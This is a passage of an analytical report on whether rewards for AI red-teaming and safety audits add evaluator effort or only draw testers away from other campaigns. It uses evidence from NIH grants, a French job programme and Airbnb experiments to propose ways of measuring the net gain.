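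Scientists responded to the money, but much more to a familiar subject. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that being in the top 1 per cent for similarity between the subject and their own work had roughly 100 times as much effect on their chance of applying as being at the 80th percentile.

Myers (2019) used these choices to estimate, in *Scientist led or mission oriented*, that a 30 per cent change of direction costs roughly $4 million, which is more than the NIH awards under any of its common grants. In an example of a change that size from the American Council on Science and Health, a scientist developing a vaccine against one virus would switch to another virus but keep the same laboratory animal and approach. The abstract of the 2018 version, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), puts the cost of a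 small change at an extra $1 million a year, a fourfold increase in funds.

Myers also compared scientists whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of winning differed because of unrelated limits on the NIH's budget. Winners published 16 to 24 per cent more than losers, according to ACSH's summary, and their work moved closer to the topic of the call. Both effects faded after four to five years. The grants apparently added research as well as redirecting it, but grants also pay for staff and equipment, so winners may have published more without working longer hours.

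If AI evaluators also find it hard to change subject, a well-paid campaign will draw most of its people from similar campaigns. A large prize for biosafety testing would have little effect on prompt-injection contests but could leave other biosafety campaigns with few evaluators. An organiser who checked only whether general red-teaming had declined would miss this.

The dollar amounts do not apply to red-teaming, because a tester who moves from chatbots to agents needs no new laboratory equipment and puts no long research programme at risk. Auditors in specialised fields are more like Myers's scientists. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing only the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. Zvi writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good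 Evaluators* that Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models at OpenAI. Neither organisation could easily take over the other's work for a higher fee.

### Demand for auditors

On 6 July 2026, the governor of Illinois signed SB 315, the first US state law to require independent safety audits of the most advanced AI models. According to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, developers must hire an auditor every year from 1 January 2028 if they have annual revenue above $500 million and train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The auditor must have demonstrated competence in the safety of such models, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The firm advises developers to identify possible auditors before the deadline.

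A company that must have an audit cannot go without one when fees rise. If the number of competent auditors stays the same, companies will bid up auditors' fees and get few extra hours of work.

Much of the demand has come sooner because of the companies' own promises. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed outside evaluators in the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman soon made a similar pledge. Later that month, six technology companies signed a White House document that included working with an independent external auditor or evaluator, as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports.

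The teams are small, but few people work in the profession. METR's team at Anthropic and Apollo Research's team at OpenAI each have six people. If all six signatories wanted one permanent team of that size, they would need 36 people. If each wanted four such teams, one for each assessor OpenAI has named, they would need 144.

No published count of qualified auditors appears to exist. The nearest figure is a rough estimate in the film *The AI Doc*, repeated in Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, that fewer than 200 people focus specifically on AI safety, against more than 20,000 working towards artificial general intelligence. If that were right, 144 auditors would be over 70 per cent of everyone in AI safety, including those who have never evaluated a model. The estimate may well be too low, but other reporting also describes a shortage. The pledges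 depend on a handful of small groups, mostly non-profits, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* (Irwin, 2026) reports that too few people have the right skills for a strong system of audits, such as the one proposed in Massachusetts.

The industry as a whole does not lack money. Anthropic and the consultancy Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. At Mercor's top rate of $84 an hour, either company's yearly share of $200 million would pay for about 2.4 million hours of work from nearly 1,600 contractors. The companies will spend much of the money on other things, but even a fraction of it could pay for more specialists than the number given in the film.

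Non-profits may still be short of funds. Anthropic is paying for Accenture's evaluation work, but non-profits would pay for the pilots it has discussed with them. A laboratory's fee could therefore draw staff away from an independent group that cannot match it, unless donors give more.

Accenture could increase the supply by assigning people who have not worked in AI safety before. But it already runs a joint business group with Anthropic, and a group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the laboratories they assess. Strict independence rules make audits more credible but reduce the number of firms that can do them.

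Laboratories can also get more from each auditor by improving access. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained that none of OpenAI's assessors could read the company's internal messages and that few could talk to its employees. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. If better access doubled what an auditor could learn in an hour, it would help as much as adding a second auditor, without taking anyone from another laboratory.

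### The same people in new places

New work can pile up on one organisation, as it did on METR within a year. METR and Redwood Research investigated the attack on Hugging Face. METR then began examining incidents at Anthropic, and later took on its embedded work at Anthropic and OpenAI. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (Apollo Research, 2026) argues that testing a finished model shortly before release comes too late, and describes Apollo's own steps towards working inside companies. If the same staff move to embedded work, the new audits will partly replace older tests. Apollo would consider this a good exchange, since it expects an hour of embedded work to reveal more than an hour of the older testing.

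People also move from evaluators to laboratories. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a paper on checking AI models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, listed Tomek Korbak at the UK AI Security Institute and Mikita Balesni at Apollo Research. Both later worked for OpenAI, which dismissed them in October 2026. CNBC reports that OpenAI said they had broken its rules on sensitive information, while both believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Joining OpenAI had taken them out of independent evaluation, though not out of AI safety. Two cases cannot show how common such moves are, and no organisation appears to have published a rate.

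### From a fixed supply to a growing one

Within a few months, higher pay can bring in extra hours only from people who already have the skills. An auditor with a full-time job has few hours to spare, so displacement is likely to be greatest for embedded audits.

Over several years, pay can also attract newcomers and support their training. No published study appears to measure how long it takes to train an AI auditor, but Irwin warns that it may take longer than many people realise. Even in bug hunting, which looks easy to enter, two of the hunters whom Akgul and colleagues interviewed said they had needed years to build the skills to take part effectively.

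Training also takes up qualified auditors' time, so the supply of auditing can fall before it rises. Suppose 100 auditors each work 1,500 hours a year. Together they take on 20 trainees. Each trainee needs 200 hours of the auditors' time in the first year and becomes a full auditor in the second.

| | No trainees | Trainees stay | Trainees leave after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditing hours, first year | 150,000 | 146,000 | 146,000 |
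| Auditing hours, second year | 150,000 | 180,000 | 150,000 |
| Both years | 300,000 | 326,000 | 296,000 |

In this invented example, training adds 26,000 hours over two years if the trainees stay, but reduces the total by 4,000 if the money runs out and they leave. A single large prize might lead to the second result, because few people will spend a year learning a trade for one contest. Trainees have better prospects under the Illinois law, which requires an audit every year.

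The history of biomedical research suggests that a shortage of specialists can turn into a surplus if funding lasts for decades. In Statecraft's *What's wrong with NIH grants*, an interviewee recalls that as the NIH's budget grew, universities added more buildings, students and scientists than the money could support. The success rate for grant applications fell from 60 per cent in the 1950s to 10 per cent in 2025, though some of that fall may have come from scientists applying more often.

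Gaps in funding can undo some of that growth. *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps*, a study described by the Good Science Project, followed laboratory staff, often graduate students and junior researchers, whose NIH grant was renewed at least 30 days late. As its title indicates, science loses some people during such gaps. An evaluation group that depends on a series of short contracts risks losing staff in the same way, even if its average income is high.

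### From contests to careers

A contest adds to the long-run supply if people who enter for the prize later make evaluation their job. Someone who goes from testing models eight hours a week to a 40-hour job as a red-teamer adds 32 hours a week to evaluation. The next contest may lose one of its best entrants as a result, and its records would show that loss but not the added hours.

Some evidence suggests that this path exists. Eight of the 24 bug hunters whom Akgul and colleagues interviewed had made professional contacts that helped their careers. Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute offered job interviews to the top performers in the agent challenge, but neither appears to have published how many people it hired this way or how long they stayed.

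Even a list of hires would not show what the contest had added, because skilled entrants might have found similar work anyway, and so might the productive newcomers at Google. A contest is more likely to have started someone's career in testing if they had never tested software or AI before. The Melbourne lawyer who topped Gray Swan's original platform had no such experience, but there is no record of whether he left law for red-teaming.

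## How to measure net gain across campaigns

To find out whether a prize adds testing or only moves it between campaigns, researchers would have to follow the same people through several campaigns and estimate how much testing those people would have done without the prize. Economists have run similar studies on job seekers and Airbnb listings.

### Choosing the campaigns, dates and records in advance

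An analyst first has to decide which campaigns a reward could affect. The best guide is which campaigns already share testers. If a tenth of a contest's entrants also worked on a rival's bounty in the past year, the analyst should include that bounty in the calculation.

The study period should begin before anyone hears of the reward and end late enough to include any dip in effort afterwards. For an annual contest, that may mean a whole year. The analyst should write down which campaigns and dates the study will cover before the reward begins. Otherwise it would be easy to pick the ones that make the reward look best.

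The next step is to add up each person's hours across campaigns without revealing who they are. If the testers consent, each organiser could turn testers' email addresses into codes, using a secret key shared by all the organisers, and send the codes and weekly hours to an independent statistician. The same address would always give the same code, so the statistician could add up a person's hours without learning their name. The key would stop anyone who doesn't have it from running known addresses through the same formula to match the codes. The statistician would give the organisers only totals, leaving out very small groups.

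Some testers will refuse to have their records linked, and the analyst should report how many. If people who work for several rival laboratories are the most likely to refuse, the linked records will understate displacement.

When the law prevents researchers from linking records, they can use surveys instead. Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2012) did this in *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?*, because they could not link their records of French job seekers to tax or social security data under confidentiality rules. They kept the first survey to ten minutes and let people answer online, by telephone or on paper, and 79 per cent responded. A survey could ask red-teamers how many hours they worked without asking for clients' names, so that people bound by non-disclosure agreements could answer. It should be repeated often, because few people can remember how they spent their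 time three months ago.

### Comparison campaigns that lose people

The hardest part is estimating the hours people would have worked without the reward. The table lists five ways to do it.

| Design | What the analyst compares | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after | One campaign's hours before and after the reward | Leaves out rivals, and a new model or tool may change turnout at the same time |
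| Comparison campaigns | The change at the target campaign and the change at others | Overstates the gain if the others lose testers |
| Random individual invitations | Total hours of invited and uninvited people | Contests and word of mouth also affect uninvited people |
| Random groups | Groups offered the reward and groups not offered it | Needs many groups with few links between them |
| Varying shares | Groups in which different shares of people receive the offer | Needs even more groups |

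Comparison campaigns can correct for events that affect everyone, such as a holiday. The usual method, difference-in-differences, subtracts the change at a comparison campaign from the change at the target. *Difference-in-Differences Estimation with Spatial Spillovers* (2021) shows what happens if the reward also affects the comparison campaign. When both would otherwise have changed by the same amount:

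estimate = effect on the target campaign − effect on the comparison campaign

In the earlier example, the target campaign rose from 250 to 400 hours while a concurrent campaign fell from 250 to 200. The target campaign gained 150 hours, and the net gain was 50. Difference-in-differences gives 150 − (−50), or 200 hours, because it adds the concurrent campaign's loss to the target's gain instead of subtracting it. If publicity had instead brought the concurrent campaign 30 extra hours, the estimate would have been 120, which is too low.

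Comparing the target with more rivals reduces this error but doesn't measure the net gain. If ten rivals had each lost five hours, comparing the target with their average would give 155 hours, close to its true gain of 150. To get the net gain, the analyst would still have to subtract the rivals' combined loss of 50 hours from the target's true gain.

A better approach is to compare both the target and its rivals with campaigns that the reward could not have affected. In the example, a third campaign that shared no testers with the others and stayed at 250 hours would show a gain of 150 at the target and a loss of 50 at the rival. The other 50 lost hours came from the months before and after. *Three's a crowd* (2026), a paper on a more elaborate version of difference-in-differences, also requires some comparison units that the spillovers do not reach. According to the paper, applied studies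 often mention spillovers only briefly, if at all.

Such campaigns may be hard to find in AI safety. A campaign that shares no testers with a jailbreaking contest probably covers a very different subject, so the release of a new chatbot might affect only one of them. Google's comparison programmes for its 2024 pay rise shared few researchers, but they also covered different kinds of flaw.

A related method, synthetic control, can make the problem worse. It compares the target campaign with a weighted average of other campaigns, giving most weight to those whose past turnout moved most like the target's. In AI testing, those may well be the campaigns that share testers with the target. According to *Estimation and Inference for Synthetic Control Methods with Spillover Effects* (2019), the bias can be much larger than in difference-in-differences when the spillovers fall on heavily weighted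 units.

### Inviting individuals at random

A laboratory that invites testers at random does not need a comparison campaign. Suppose it invites a random half of its registered testers to a paid campaign and records everyone's hours across all campaigns. Suppose also that invited testers average three more hours on the paid campaign and two fewer hours elsewhere than uninvited testers. The net gain is one hour per invited tester, and the net share is one third.

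This works only if the invitations do not affect people who are not invited. A contest with a fixed prize pool does not meet this condition, because entrants work fewer hours when more people compete. In the earlier contest model, entrants work 32 hours each when there are five of them and 18 hours each when there are ten. Suppose a laboratory with ten testers runs a trial by inviting five of them. Based on the trial, it would expect a total of 320 hours if it opened the contest to all ten, but they would work only 180.

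The trial can also give misleading results when everyone may enter but only half are offered a bonus. People with the bonus work more, which reduces the others' chances of winning, so some of the others may cut their hours or leave. The gap between the two groups then includes those lost hours, as it does when a rival campaign loses testers.

Word of mouth instead narrows the gap between treated and untreated people, a problem that Lacetera and colleagues faced in their gift-card experiment. *Identification and Estimation of Spillover Effects in Randomized Experiments* (2017) shows that when a treatment also benefits untreated people, this spillover can bias the estimated effect towards zero. Because competition and word of mouth can occur in the same campaign, the analyst may not know whether the estimate is too high or too low.

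Flat hourly pay with no limit on places avoids the contest problem. The laboratory could also ask uninvited testers afterwards whether they had heard of the offer. It should not simply drop those who had, because well-connected testers may differ from the rest.

### Randomising groups

If people mostly compete with and talk to others in their own group, the organiser can offer the reward to whole groups chosen at random. Holtz, Lobel and colleagues (2020), in *Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Pricing Experiments*, tested how much difference this makes at Airbnb. They grouped listings that people tended to view in the same search session. In a quarter of the groups, they assigned a higher or lower booking fee to each listing separately. In the rest, they gave every listing in a group the same fee.

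When Holtz and colleagues assigned fees listing by listing, guests who avoided a listing with a higher fee could book a similar one with a lower fee. Each such switch widened the gap in bookings twice, because the higher-fee listing lost a booking and the lower-fee listing gained one. They estimated that 32.6 per cent of the apparent effect was bias from these spillovers. This is a lower bound, because grouping listings reduces the bias but may not remove all of it.

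A second Airbnb experiment changed the prices the site suggested to hosts. Bias made up an estimated 54 per cent of the apparent effect, but the experiment was too small to rule out zero bias, partly because many hosts did not follow the suggestions. Measuring the effect of an AI prize has the same difficulty, since most people who receive an invitation may ignore it.

Red-teamers can be grouped by country or university, and Singapore's challenge already recruits through a partner institution in each country. But online testers from different countries meet on the same chat servers and compete for the same bounties, which makes red-teamers harder to group than holiday homes. An analyst could use linked records to group people who tend to enter the same campaigns, as Holtz and colleagues used searches to group homes.

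### Varying how many people receive the offer

Randomising whole groups measures the effect of offering a reward to everyone in a group, but not the effect on people who receive no offer when their neighbours do. Crépon and colleagues measured both in a French programme in which private agencies gave unemployed young graduates intensive help finding a job. They randomly assigned each of 235 local areas a share of eligible job seekers to be offered help (0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent), then randomly chose who would receive the offer within each area.

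The areas where nobody received an offer show what happens without the programme. The figures below are differences in the chance of having a long-term job after eight months, among graduates who were not employed at the start.

| Comparison | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|
| People offered help and neighbours not offered it | +2.5 |
| People not offered help and people in areas with no offers | −2.1 |
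| People offered help and people in areas with no offers | +0.3 |

The figures do not add up exactly because of rounding. An ordinary trial that compared neighbours would have reported the 2.5-point difference and missed that most of it came from losses among people without an offer. J-PAL, a network of researchers who run randomised trials, makes this point in its summary. It also reports that in areas with extremely competitive job markets, people without an offer were 7.7 points less likely to have a long-term job than people in areas with no offers. By 12 months, the gains had disappeared.

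The evidence for displacement is suggestive but not strong. The loss of 2.1 points is significant only at the 10 per cent level, and the 95 per cent interval around the net effect of 0.3 runs from about −1.9 to +2.5. Most of the loss fell on men, which the researchers had not expected and could not fully explain. They also found no clear sign that losses grew as more people in an area received an offer, but this test was weak. Eligible graduates made up only 19 per cent of young job seekers on average, so even raising the share of them offered help from 25 to 75 per cent changed the share among all young job seekers by less than ten points. A contest platform will have the same problem if it can vary invitations only among its own members and they are a small part of all testers.

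Crépon and colleagues also lacked data on losses among people who were not eligible for the programme. In AI testing, the equivalent group would be testers outside the platforms that share records.

Partway through the experiment, the ministry offered the job agencies a separate, better-paid contract. The agencies seem to have turned to that work and almost stopped enrolling people in the experimental programme. Some people in the comparison group also joined the new scheme. The researchers left the affected months out of their analysis. If a rival laboratory doubled its prize halfway through a red-teaming study, it could disrupt the study in the same way, so the analyst should keep a dated list of other campaigns' rewards.

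For red-teaming, an organiser could work with university testing clubs and offer paid places to none, half or all of each club's members. If uninvited members of the half-invited clubs worked fewer hours than members of clubs with no offers, the paid places had reduced the uninvited members' effort, and if they worked more, word of mouth had probably increased it. The shares chosen also affect how precise the estimates are. Cai and Pouget-Abadie (2022) found in *Optimizing Randomized and Deterministic Saturation Designs under Interference* that when people affect each other, the best design may be neither the usual randomisation of individuals nor treating whole groups.

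The method still assumes that people in one group do not affect those in another. With few groups, ordinary statistical tests can also be unreliable. *Randomization Tests in Randomized Saturation Designs* (Liu, Shaikh and Zhong, 2026) proposes comparing the actual result with every result that another assignment of the shares could have produced. The test selects untreated people in groups with two different shares, keeps their outcomes fixed, and swaps the shares between the groups. If the share makes no difference to untreated people, every arrangement is equally likely.

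Suppose two clubs have 20 per cent of members invited and two have 60 per cent. There are six ways to assign the shares, so even the most extreme result would occur by chance one time in six, and this test could never be significant at the 5 per cent level. With three clubs at each share there are 20 possible assignments, just enough for a one-sided test at that level, and with four at each there are 70.

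### How much data a study needs

The calculations below use invented numbers. They aim for 80 per cent power, meaning an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect if it exists, and the usual 5 per cent significance level. The number of observations needed in each arm, such as the invited and uninvited groups, is:

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation / effect)²

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power, so the formula simplifies to 15.68 times the squared ratio.

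Suppose a campaign's monthly total has a standard deviation of 150 hours, and the organiser wants to detect a rise of 50 hours. The ratio of the standard deviation to the rise is 3, so the study needs about 141 months in each arm. A before-and-after comparison would take more than 23 years, and the models under test would have changed many times by then. The formula also assumes that each month is independent, so the comparison would take even longer if busy months tended to follow each other.

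Counting individuals is more practical. If people's hours have a standard deviation of 8 and the reward adds one hour per person, the study needs about 1,004 people in each arm. The total is about the same as the number of people who entered Gray Swan's agent challenge. The next table shows how the required number changes.

| What the study has to detect | People needed in each arm |
|---|---|
| 3 extra hours per person in the target campaign | 112 |
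| 1 extra hour per person across all campaigns | 1,004 |
| 1 extra hour per person, randomising groups of 50 | about 3,500 (70 groups) |
| 1 extra hour from each of the 35% who take part | about 8,200 |

The first two rows describe the same reward if its net share is one third. A trial with 112 people in each arm would be large enough to detect the target campaign's gain in hours, but detecting the net gain would take nine times as many people. In practice, a person's total hours probably vary more than their hours in one campaign, so the trial would need to be even larger.

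Members of a group tend to resemble each other, so each additional member adds less new information. The third row assumes that 5 per cent of the variation in hours lies between groups. The last row assumes that 35 per cent of invited testers take part, the same share as the French job seekers who took up the offer of help. If each participant adds one hour, the average gain is 0.35 hours per invited person.

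A trial needs fewer people if the analyst uses each person's earlier hours to predict their later ones. If the correlation between the two is 0.7, the number needed in each arm falls by about half, from 1,004 to about 510. Combining several campaigns also helps, as long as the organisers use the same definitions. Specialised audits have too few people for such a trial, so a record of where each auditor worked before and after may be the best available evidence.

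Even a study of the recommended size gives an imprecise net share. Suppose a trial with 1,004 people in each arm estimates a gain of three hours per person in the target campaign and one hour overall, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.3 to 1.7 hours for the overall gain. If we treat the three hours as exact, the net share is 0.33, with an interval from 0.10 to 0.57. To account for the uncertainty in both gains, the analyst would resample the trial's participants many times and calculate both gains each time, as Wang and colleagues did with Google's bugs to find the range of their elasticities. If the gain in the target campaign could be close to zero, the net share becomes meaningless, and the analyst should report only the gains in hours.

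### What to count

Hours of human work are the most direct measure of effort. A platform can estimate them from its logs by leaving out long gaps in activity, though this misses time spent reading or planning. When AI tools write submissions, the number of submissions no longer reflects human hours, so the analyst should record machine time separately. Machine time may be easier to increase without taking it from another campaign, because an expert has limited free time but can rent more machines if the prize is large enough.

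Organisers ultimately want to find faults, but more effort does not always uncover more of them. Suppose a model has 40 faults that are equally easy to find, and each successful attempt finds one at random. The first 100 successful attempts would uncover about 37 different faults, and another 100 would add only about three more.

A count of reports would not measure net gain. At Google, one report can lead to several bugs, and reviewers merge bugs that have the same underlying cause. Wang and colleagues counted the merged bugs and dated each by when its report arrived, so review delays did not affect the timing. An analyst studying several AI campaigns also has to merge duplicate findings that different organisers received. If a tester submits the same jailbreak to two laboratories, each receives a valid finding, but together they learn of only one method of attack. Both reports may still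 be useful if the laboratories have to fix their models separately, so the analyst should publish the total with and without merging.

Weighting findings by severity helps, but whether a reward appears to increase the total can depend on the weights. Suppose testers find two critical and ten medium faults in a campaign without a reward, and four critical and six medium faults with one. The count falls from 12 to 10. If a critical fault counts as 10 and a medium one as 2, the weighted total rises from 40 to 52. If a critical fault counts as 3 and a medium one still counts as 2, the total falls from 26 to 24. The organiser should choose the weights before the campaign and publish the number of faults at each level, so that others can apply their own weights.

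The result also depends on how a serious fault is defined. After Google's pay rise, bugs that reviewers rated high or critical in severity rose from 9.9 to 15.3 a month, but chance could produce the gap found by the jump test about four times in ten. The evidence of a rise was much stronger for Tier 0 bugs. Both measures are reasonable, since severity describes the attack and the tier describes its target. An analyst who chose between them after seeing the results could make the evidence look stronger or weaker.

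Reviewers should count new kinds of fault separately. Another variation on a known jailbreak may be valid and severe, but a new method could change how developers protect every model. Reviewers may disagree about what is new, so two of them should classify the same sample independently and report how often they agree.

The time reviewers spend checking reports can cancel a gain. If a reward attracts 200 extra reports and each takes 15 minutes to check, reviewers spend 50 hours on them, which equals the whole net gain in the earlier example. If they would otherwise have spent those hours testing the model, the reward has added no evaluation hours overall, though the reports may still contain better findings than the reviewers would have made.

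### What an organiser could publish

An organiser does not need to run a trial to help others measure net gain. Contest platforms probably already hold most of the data for a basic report, which could include:

- the dates when it announced, opened and closed the campaign, and any change to the reward
- how it invited people and divided the money
- the number of participants and their weekly hours, from before the announcement until well after the close, with machine time separate
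- how many participants had entered its previous campaign, and how many entered the next
- hours that participants worked on other campaigns, with the share of people who agreed to linking or answered the survey
- reports received, duplicates, valid findings by severity, and new kinds of fault
- hours spent on reviewing, and any reduction in the organiser's own testing
- the total extra cost of the reward, including staff time
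- its estimate of what would have happened without the reward, the method behind it, and the net gain and net share with their intervals

Totals would be enough for most of these items, so the organiser would not have to reveal anyone's identity or the details of unfixed faults. The organiser could delay publication if weekly turnout figures might help a competitor.

The most useful figure for a decision is the extra cost divided by the net gain in hours or findings. The French programme shows how much ignoring displacement can change the result. Crépon and colleagues calculated that an analyst who ignored it would conclude that €100,000 of extra spending helped 9.7 more people find a long-term job within eight months. But their best estimates were that, for every 1,000 people who received the help, 36 found a job because of it and 48 others in the same areas failed to find one as a result.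 On those figures, the spending added no jobs overall, although the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a small gain.

For the red-teaming trial, suppose the reward for the 1,004 invited testers costs an extra $100,000. The target campaign gains about 3,000 hours at $33 each, less than half of Mercor's lowest advertised rate of $70. Across all campaigns, the net gain is about 1,000 hours at $100 each, more than Mercor's top rate of $84. Given the interval around the net gain, a net hour could cost from about $59 to $332, so the organiser could not be sure that the reward was worse value than hiring contractors.
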